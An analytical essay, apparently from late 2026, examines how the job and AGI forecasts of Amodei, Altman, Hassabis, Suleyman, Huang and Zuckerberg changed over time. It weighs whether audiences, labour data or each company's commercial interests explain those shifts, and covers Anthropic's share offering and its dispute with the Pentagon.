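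The delay before firms adopt AI may explain some of this difference. But if he already believed in February that 99 per cent accuracy isn't enough for full automation, he must have expected AI to get well past that within 18 months. More likely, he has changed his prediction, although he hasn't clearly withdrawn the old one. He may also have endorsed Acemoglu's essay mainly for its argument that AI and people should work together, and given the numbers less thought.

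The trigger is hard to identify. National job figures were stable in both February and October. Public opinion was getting worse. In a Pew survey reported by Asianet Newsable, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Microsoft had also cut about 4,800 jobs in July. At least one investor, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, welcomed the October post, calling Suleyman "the statesman AI needs".

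### Hassabis brings AGI closer

Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution hardly changed between August 2025 and June 2026, but his date for AGI moved closer. He had been saying about 2030, but in October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his estimate from the previous December.

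| When he said it | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| Earlier in 2026 | Three to five years | About 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's first and last estimates were only ten months apart, so if he had kept to the same dates, five to ten years would have become roughly four to nine. Exactly how his estimate changed is uncertain, because The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that other outlets cite longer estimates from Davos and from a summit in India in February.

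This is a new prediction, since he still requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a test in which developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with AI agents. Labour data are irrelevant to this forecast, because the date of AGI depends on the technology.

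The change also brings Hassabis much closer to Amodei. Their dates were two or three years apart earlier in the year, but Amodei's range, mid-2027 to mid-2028, now ends only a few months before Hassabis's begins.

According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may therefore believe something a little less dramatic than "the foothills of the singularity". A nearer date would serve the same purpose, so his admission also casts some doubt on his forecast date, though less, because people will be able to check it in 2029.

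His remarks on regulation also varied with the occasion. At a summit in Dublin in October, he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. A week later, The Wall Street Journal quoted him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Wanting better safety standards is consistent with fearing badly written laws, though The Free Press Journal finds the two remarks hard to reconcile.

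### Huang and Zuckerberg

Huang's forecast has changed the least of the six. In May 2023 he told graduates of National Taiwan University that AI would create new jobs, make some obsolete and change all of them, according to El Cronista's *Jensen Huang, expresidente de Nvidia*. He added that the person who takes your job will be an expert in AI, and he said almost the same thing at Stanford three years later.

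How much Huang says about obsolete jobs depends on who is asking. On Bloomberg in June 2026, he dismissed the idea that AI reduces jobs as "complete nonsense" and said that companies were employing more software engineers (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*). In Berlin in October, he again rejected fears of widespread job losses. When a journalist then asked what would happen to office workers whose jobs might vanish, he replied that old businesses disappear as new ones appear, that the world needs some jobs less than it used to, and that he thinks this is a good thing (Globes, 2026, *ג'נסן הואנג עוקץ את אינטל*).

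Both answers can be true, because one is about total employment and the other is about particular jobs. If AI eliminates 100 jobs in a town and creates 110, it hasn't reduced employment, but up to 100 people still have to find new work. Investors can reasonably care about the total, but workers also need to know whether their own jobs are among the 100 eliminated.

The new jobs he mentions also vary. On Bloomberg he talked about software engineers, and in Berlin about electricians, builders and telecoms engineers. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'* (Fore, 2026) reports that he also promised hundreds of thousands of jobs, some for people who like to make things with their hands. Even 900,000 jobs would be only about half a per cent of the US labour force, so the promise is better evidence about data centre construction than about whether total employment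 will grow.

Huang is more modest with students. In a CNN interview, he told them to stay in school and learn to use AI, but admitted that he didn't know which career would be the most successful, according to Infobae's *El mensaje del ex CEO de Nvidia a los estudiantes* (2026). He also said that he would avoid anything that discourages children from wanting a bigger future. That is sensible advice, but it means his optimism is partly meant to encourage people, just as Hassabis's urgency is partly meant to make governments act. Neither man's tone reflects only what he expects.

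Zuckerberg's argument hardly changed over the summer. In his interview with Complex, he said there should theoretically be more jobs in future if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate, according to iFeng. He made the same argument in his August essay, where he was slightly more confident about which would happen faster.

Meta's employees had reason to be less confident, because the company began cutting 8,000 jobs in May. Zuckerberg can expect more jobs in the economy and fewer at Meta without contradicting himself. But workers can lose their jobs long before AI can do them, because companies lay people off to free up money for AI. iFeng points out that such layoffs have coincided with optimism like Zuckerberg's.

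### Reversals that come from bad dates

Some apparent shifts are reporting errors. Asianet Newsable dates Suleyman's 12-to-18-month forecast to May 2026, but he made it in February. The wrong date makes it seem that he issued his warning in the same month that Altman and Amodei were softening theirs, and then took it back within weeks.

Amodei's interview with Anderson Cooper caused a similar problem. It aired in November 2025, and a year later IBTimes UK reported it under the present-tense headline *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. The article gives the date, but someone who saw only the headline would conclude that Amodei had returned to his old forecast after a few months of optimism, and would put the deadline a year too late.

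Exaggerating the original forecast has the same effect as misdating it. Mousicos writes that Amodei predicted AI could wipe out *all* white-collar jobs, but Amodei had said half of the entry-level ones. Anything he said afterwards would look like a retreat from the exaggerated version.

### What else changed at the same time

Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, wrote in November 2026 that the industry's statements on jobs had "dramatically altered since May" and that the demands of the market had obviously dictated this. That overstates the change, at least for Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg. Nor is the cause obvious, because several things changed at about the same time:

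| Shift | Kind of change | Labour data | Listeners | Speaker's or company's situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2026 | New prediction about pace | Calm overall, worse for the young | A bank's conference, after an essay for everyone | OpenAI preparing to sell shares by July |
| Amodei, May 2026 | Emphasis | Calm overall, worse for the young | Finance, after the general public | Pentagon lawsuit; share offering filed by July |
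| Amodei, June 2026 | Emphasis | Little change in a month | Policymakers, after finance | Launching proposals for new laws |
| Suleyman, June 2026 | Partly definition | Calm overall | Podcast listeners, after business readers | No obvious change |
| Suleyman, October 2026 | Probably a new prediction | Calm overall | His followers on X | Job cuts in July |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | New prediction about AGI | Irrelevant | Magazine readers | New role since August |

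MIT economist David Autor gave two explanations in iFeng's report. The executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that it's terrible business to say your great new product will destroy the economy. Either explanation would have led to the same speeches in the same month.

Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy adviser cited by Wallstreetcn, thinks the executives' audience changed. In 2025, he says, they spoke to technology media that rewarded bold claims, and in 2026 they faced bankers, small investors and a public that had lost patience. This account fits Altman better than Amodei, who gave his 2025 warnings to a foreign-policy think tank, a general news site and a television audience.

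Some evidence suggests that salesmanship doesn't fully explain the shift. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to lead to large job cuts fell from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026, iFeng reports. Most of them presumably don't sell AI, so they had less reason to promote it. They may have found in their own companies that people were harder to replace than they had thought, or the changed forecasts of people like Altman may have influenced them.

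We can therefore infer very little about an executive's motives from a softer statement alone. Suppose that, in the conditions of mid-2026, an executive who had changed his mind would soften his message 80 per cent of the time, and one who only wanted to please his listeners would do so 90 per cent of the time. If we initially thought the two equally likely, hearing the softer message should raise our estimate of the chance that he is just pleasing his listeners from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

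Statements made close together better show the effect of audience, because the data and the company's finances barely have time to change. Amodei's briefing and essay were about a month apart, and Altman's talks at Stanford and in Abu Dhabi were at most a few weeks apart. In both cases, he told different audiences different but compatible parts of his view. The audience can explain a good deal about which part of a forecast people hear, but it's much less clear that it explains changes in the forecast itself, such as Altman's slower pace or Hassabis's nearer date.

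## What each company stands to gain from its leader's forecast

A leader's forecast can make or lose money for their company. Huang sells chips to people who expect to need a lot of AI, and Amodei sells AI that does office work. Critics therefore suspect each of the six of predicting whatever is good for business. This is hard to check because it is often unclear which forecast would help each company.

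### What the six companies sell

| Company | Main business | A forecast that would help it | A forecast that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for data centres | Many companies need AI, and employment grows | A few labs build all the AI, or the public turns against data centres |
| Anthropic | AI for businesses | AI can soon do most office work | AI stays a minor aid, or is too dangerous to release |
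| OpenAI | ChatGPT and AI for businesses | AI becomes far more useful and life stays good | AI takes its subscribers' jobs |
| Microsoft | Office software sold per user, and cloud computing | AI helps staff, who each need a licence | Offices employ far fewer people |
| Meta | Advertising | Everyone has an agent and many people start businesses | Mass unemployment cuts consumer spending |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and subscriptions | Almost any in which people use a lot of AI | A deep recession |

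Anthropic has the most obvious reason to predict that AI will take over office work. Much of its growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office tasks, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year ago. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

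Anthropic also needs this growth to continue. It had $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a pace of about $68 billion a year, and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace, and Anthropic will have to make many of the payments even if demand falls short.

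But Anthropic could do very well without mass unemployment. Suppose AI takes over only 5 per cent of the world's work, as Acemoglu expects for the United States. If firms pay $50 trillion a year in wages, the figure Patel used, that work costs them about $2.5 trillion. If AI companies charged a tenth of that, they would earn $250 billion a year, almost four times Anthropic's current revenue. So Amodei could have given investors a much calmer forecast than the one he gave Axios in 2025.

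Microsoft's interests are harder to work out, because it could make up for lost software subscriptions by selling AI agents. A firm with 1,000 employees that pays £25 a month for each person's software would pay Microsoft £300,000 a year. If AI replaced half of them, Microsoft would lose £150,000 a year. On subscriptions alone, Suleyman's February forecast was therefore bad for Microsoft, and his later message that AI helps workers was better. But if the 500 people earned £40,000 each, the firm would save £20 million a year, and Microsoft could recover its loss by charging less than 1 per cent of that for the agents that replaced them.

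Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. It spent $31.08 billion on capital projects in the same quarter and had only $784 million of free cash flow. Zuckerberg's forecast suits an advertising company. Unemployed people buy less of what they see on Instagram, though they may spend more time there. A world of small companies would also contain many more potential advertisers.

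OpenAI sells to individuals as well as companies. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to get ahead at work may not want to hear that it will soon replace her, so Altman has some reason to sound reassuring. He also needs investors to believe that the technology will change the world, and his forecast of a "new renaissance" serves both purposes.

Huang benefits if many different companies build AI, because a single dominant lab could bargain down the price of his chips. More jobs would also make data centres easier to defend politically. But he would presumably sell many chips in a fast takeoff too, and he hardly talks about one.

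Google earns money in so many ways that Hassabis could make almost any forecast without hurting it. It even profits when its rival Anthropic succeeds. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the price investors paid in November, and Anthropic expects to pay Google between $125 billion and $150 billion for computing capacity. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also joined three other firms in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Huang, Suleyman and Hassabis therefore all work for companies that gain when Amodei's company does well.

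### The same forecast attracts investors and alarms voters

A leader who predicts mass automation tells investors that the company's product is powerful, but also tells voters that their jobs are at risk. Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that Americans in both parties largely oppose data centres and worry about AI displacing jobs. By August 2026, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on campaign advertisements against data centres.

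In his June essay, Amodei connects these two worries, calling hostility to data centres largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, a frightening forecast about jobs could make it harder for Anthropic to get the computing power it needs, even if the forecast has nothing to do with electricity or water.

It is therefore hard to tell whether such a forecast helps a company overall. Suppose the forecast makes investors value a £100 share at £110, but also creates a 20 per cent chance of a law that would halve the company's value. The share then has an 80 per cent chance of being worth £110 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth £55, which averages £99. Shareholders would have been slightly better off if the chief executive had kept quiet. If the chance of the law were only 10 per cent, the average would be £104.50 and shareholders would have gained from the forecast.

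Nobody knows the real probabilities, and executives may judge them differently. David Autor says it is terrible business to tell people your product will destroy the economy. That seems right for a company that sells to the general public, but less obviously right for one that sells to employers, who might like the idea of a smaller wage bill.

### Huang's charge against Amodei

Huang made the best-known accusation of self-interest at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accused Amodei of believing that "AI is so scary that only they should do it", that it is too expensive for anyone else, and that it is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). In Huang's view, Amodei uses his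 jobs forecast to argue that only Anthropic should build AI.

Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. A spokesperson said Amodei wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors.

Anthropic's reply describes Amodei's public statements accurately, but rules that apply to every company can still favour large ones. If a mandatory safety test cost $10 million, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in less than an hour and a half, while a startup with $100 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on the test. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem because it covers only models trained with computing power above a set threshold, and few startups could afford to train one. It would still burden a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

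Huang's version exaggerates something many people at Anthropic do seem to believe. According to CNA, the dominant view among the company's researchers is that AI needs a safe pair of hands. They could sincerely believe this and also profit from it.

### Zuckerberg's charge, and the missing word

Zuckerberg's criticism is broader, and he doesn't name anyone. In the August letter on Meta's website, he wrote that he doesn't understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". He also thinks it's dangerous for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

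*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The usual argument for building AI despite such risks is that others would build it anyway, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders.

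Whether that argument works depends on how Anthropic's presence affects other labs. If careful leadership would lower the risk from 25 to 20 per cent, but an extra competitor makes all the labs hurry and raises it by 10 points, Anthropic has increased the risk overall. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

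In a critical article about Zuckerberg's letter, PPC Land reported that the phrase "balance of power" appears 23 times in about 6,500 words, while the word "advertising" never appears. The letter doesn't mention Facebook or Instagram either, although they bring in most of the money that pays for Meta's AI.

Zuckerberg promises a free version of his personal agent for billions of people, but he doesn't explain who will pay for it. This omission matters for his promise that the agent will share its user's goals instead of the company's, though it isn't evidence that his forecast is wrong. The agent in his letter plans recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. A flour company would presumably pay to have the agent choose its brand.

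PPC Land also found in Meta's accounts that the company already earns a lot from automation, even though Zuckerberg argues that invention will be a more valuable use of computing power than automating existing jobs. Meta's Advantage+ software, which automates work that media buyers used to do, handles advertising worth more than $75 billion a year, or nearly a third of the company's advertising revenue at its second-quarter pace.

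### What each leader wants governments to do

If an executive's forecast is sincere, the policies he supports should fit it. Someone who expects a dangerous technology within two years should want rules soon, even if they inconvenience his company.

| Executive | Position | How it could help his company | How it could hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Binding tests, power to block releases, a slower pace | New rivals face higher costs | Delays to its own models |
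| Hassabis | Higher safety standards, but no badly written laws | Google can afford to comply | Slower releases |
| Altman | Limits on how far superintelligence can outstrip people | Rivals can't pull far ahead | A ceiling on its best product |
| Suleyman | Developers who can't control their systems should stop | Microsoft can keep selling other software | Its own AI models might have to stop |
| Zuckerberg | Early government access to models, but no release delays | Faster releases and lower costs | Officials see unfinished models |
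| Huang | Safety through developing AI in the open | More companies buy chips | Few obvious costs |

Amodei's demands are the most detailed. In his June essay he compared advanced AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly commercially. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. He also wants protections against political favouritism, so that officials can't use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike. In September he went further and argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

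This fits his forecast, but there is a limit to how much he will do alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. Amodei is asking governments to slow this same process.

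A lab can want a rule that binds everyone and still race until it gets one, without being hypocritical. If one lab waits six months while four others carry on, it loses customers and barely delays the dangerous technology, whereas if all five wait, none falls behind the others. But a lab that only wanted to look responsible could take the same position, since it gives up nothing until the others agree.

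Zuckerberg argues that delaying American model releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. He would instead give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers could start fixing security problems before release. He has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them. This might sometimes slow Meta down, but shareholders can't easily judge how independent the directors will be, because Zuckerberg controls the company.

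Some of Zuckerberg's other positions clearly suit Meta. He wants to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which mostly benefits companies that are behind. He also supports American export controls on chips, which slow foreign labs without reducing Meta's own supply. Nvidia loses customers because of these controls.

Huang told reporters in Paris that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, not "in a dark room". Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI were later among 77 firms that signed a letter in a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The letter led to contested accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban such models. People who run their own models need chips, so the openness Huang advocates would also help Nvidia's sales.

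The policies these executives support match their fears about losing control of AI better than their forecasts about jobs. Altman expects no jobs apocalypse but wants limits on superintelligence. Suleyman shared an estimate that AI will take over 5 per cent of work, and about six weeks later said that some developers should stop building. These positions are consistent, because an AI could be hard to control without putting many people out of work.

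### Did the tone change as the share offering approached?

Anthropic's listing is a rough test, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to be careful about what it says. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon.

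| Date in 2026 | Stage of the offering | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Four weeks before the draft filing | Firms can do more with the same resources |
| 1 June | Anthropic files a confidential draft | None |
| June | Regulators reviewing the draft | A "decent possibility" of lasting job loss |
| 12 September | Six weeks before the public filing | The industry should slow down |
| 26 October | Prospectus becomes public | Economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than before |
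| 19 November | Trading begins | Economic disruption is still a serious risk |
| 30 November | Eleven days after the listing | "Everything is happening faster" |

Anthropic (2026) announced the draft filing the day it submitted it. Amodei sounded more alarmed as November approached, the opposite of what we would expect if the offering had made him play down the risks. The May briefing might have been an early attempt to reassure investors, but his essay on lasting job losses came out within weeks of it.

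Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than Amodei's essays, because American companies have to tell investors about serious risks and may be sued if they leave one out. Even so, its risk section is unusually long, at 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent. SpaceX used 38 of about 250 pages when it went public in June. Anthropic wrote that AI's economic disruption would resemble that of earlier technologies but be larger, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It gave no figure for unemployment in that passage.

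Some critics think the warnings were too weak. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound more like a normal company. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies need a second prospectus that sets out the risks to everyone else. People who might lose their jobs have different questions from investors, who mainly want to know whether a rogue AI would reduce the value of their shares.

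Strong warnings can also help to sell shares, because a product that could threaten the world must be very powerful. The offering therefore counts against the idea that Amodei went quiet to please investors, but it doesn't show whether he meant to warn them or impress them. He has limited financial reason to seek a high share price on the first day of trading, because Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

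OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year. Altman was still talking about a "new renaissance" in December, but the delay reveals little because a company with an offering ahead of it has much the same reasons to be careful. Suleyman is a more useful comparison because he softened his message in June and again in October, even though Microsoft has been a public company for decades. Something other than a share offering must have been enough to make him do so.

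### Do people without a company disagree as much?

People with no AI company to promote also disagree, which suggests that self-interest doesn't explain the whole spread of forecasts. Acemoglu expects AI to add very little to growth, while Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has warned of mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to take decades, but July's statement by economists and researchers warns of large-scale job losses within one decade.

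Outsiders disagree even about what has happened so far. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who expects AI to increase employment, says it has delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Ramp and Gusto found that firms that use AI tend to add staff, though this doesn't show that they make more profit.

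Few of these people are completely disinterested. Acemoglu's essay appeared in Microsoft AI's magazine, although he had reached his estimate long before. Academics can build a reputation on a striking forecast, and journalists are more likely to call someone who predicts catastrophe or no change at all. None of them needs to sell chips or office software, yet they disagree at least as widely as the six executives.

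Self-interest might still explain which executive holds which view. Suppose we could sort the six companies into three that gain from alarming forecasts and three that gain from calm ones, and that three of the leaders were alarmed and three calm. If the views were assigned at random, all six would match their companies' interests only one time in 20, so a perfect match would be decent evidence of bias.

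We can't confidently sort the companies by what they gain from their leaders' forecasts. Amodei predicted fewer jobs, and critics say he is advertising how powerful Claude is. If he had predicted more, they would have said he was reassuring his corporate customers. Because self-interest could explain either forecast, the one he made isn't much evidence of self-interest.

### Statements that cost something

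An executive's words are more credible if he loses something by standing by them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case among the six companies. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk.

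In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends and might lead customers to delay purchases.

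Anthropic also expects its views on regulation to cause trouble, and has warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the company still has no plans to change its behaviour.

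This is good evidence that Amodei will sometimes accept losses for his principles. It is only indirect evidence about his forecast for jobs, because the Pentagon objected to limits on military use and not to anything he said about unemployment. Anthropic also grew extraordinarily fast despite the loss. Some customers and employees may have liked the company better for standing up to the government.

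His other commitments have cost less so far. Anthropic has promised $200 million for work with governments on economic change, which is little more than one day's revenue. He once suggested a 3 per cent tax on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic about $2 billion a year, but only if Congress passed it. On the day of the listing he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Keeping that promise will cost Anthropic revenue if a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own.

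Altman did himself less harm when he admitted that his intuitions about entry-level jobs had been wrong. Forecasters usually find such public admissions uncomfortable, but this one also made his product sound less threatening. Suleyman's February forecast seems to have embarrassed him somewhat, since he spent part of the summer explaining it.

Meta expects to invest between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. This shows that Zuckerberg expects AI to be valuable, but he could make the same investment whether he expected AI to create jobs or destroy them. Huang's optimism about employment has not obviously hurt Nvidia and may even help it, but that doesn't make his forecast wrong or insincere.

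### The belief may have come before the business

Executives may adopt forecasts that suit their companies, but their forecasts may also have led them to those companies in the first place. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has a good reason to start an AI lab, while someone who expects little from AI will probably do something else.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Many of them reportedly left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction and its approach to safety. They did not yet have Claude to sell or the $68 billion a year in revenue that Anthropic now has to protect, so their worries about AI can't have started as advertising for Claude, although they already worked in the industry.

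Altman was similarly warning about AI's effect on jobs by 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI and seven years before it released ChatGPT. Hassabis and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when predicting human-level AI was more likely to deter investors than attract them.

This kind of selection could fill a company with believers even if nobody changed their mind for money. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect a fast takeoff. If 20 per cent of them join a lab that is trying to build AGI, but only 1 per cent of the other 900 do, the lab ends up with 20 researchers who expect a fast takeoff and nine who don't. More than two-thirds of its researchers then hold that view, compared with a tenth of the field, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that they hold it because of their salaries.

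Huang and Zuckerberg moved into AI from companies that were already successful, Huang's in graphics chips and Zuckerberg's in social networking. They have also been the most consistent of the six in predicting more jobs. Perhaps the other four set out to build AGI because they expected it to change everything, while Huang and Zuckerberg see it as the next big product in a long series. But six people are far too few to establish a pattern, and the same split would appear if running an established company made people more optimistic about established ways of life.

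Even a belief that began sincerely can become hard to give up. Amodei and his co-founders hold shares worth a fortune and control 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic. If the evidence favoured slower progress, accepting it would mean admitting that the company had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power it might not need. Huang would find it just as awkward to admit that his best customers were putting people out of work.
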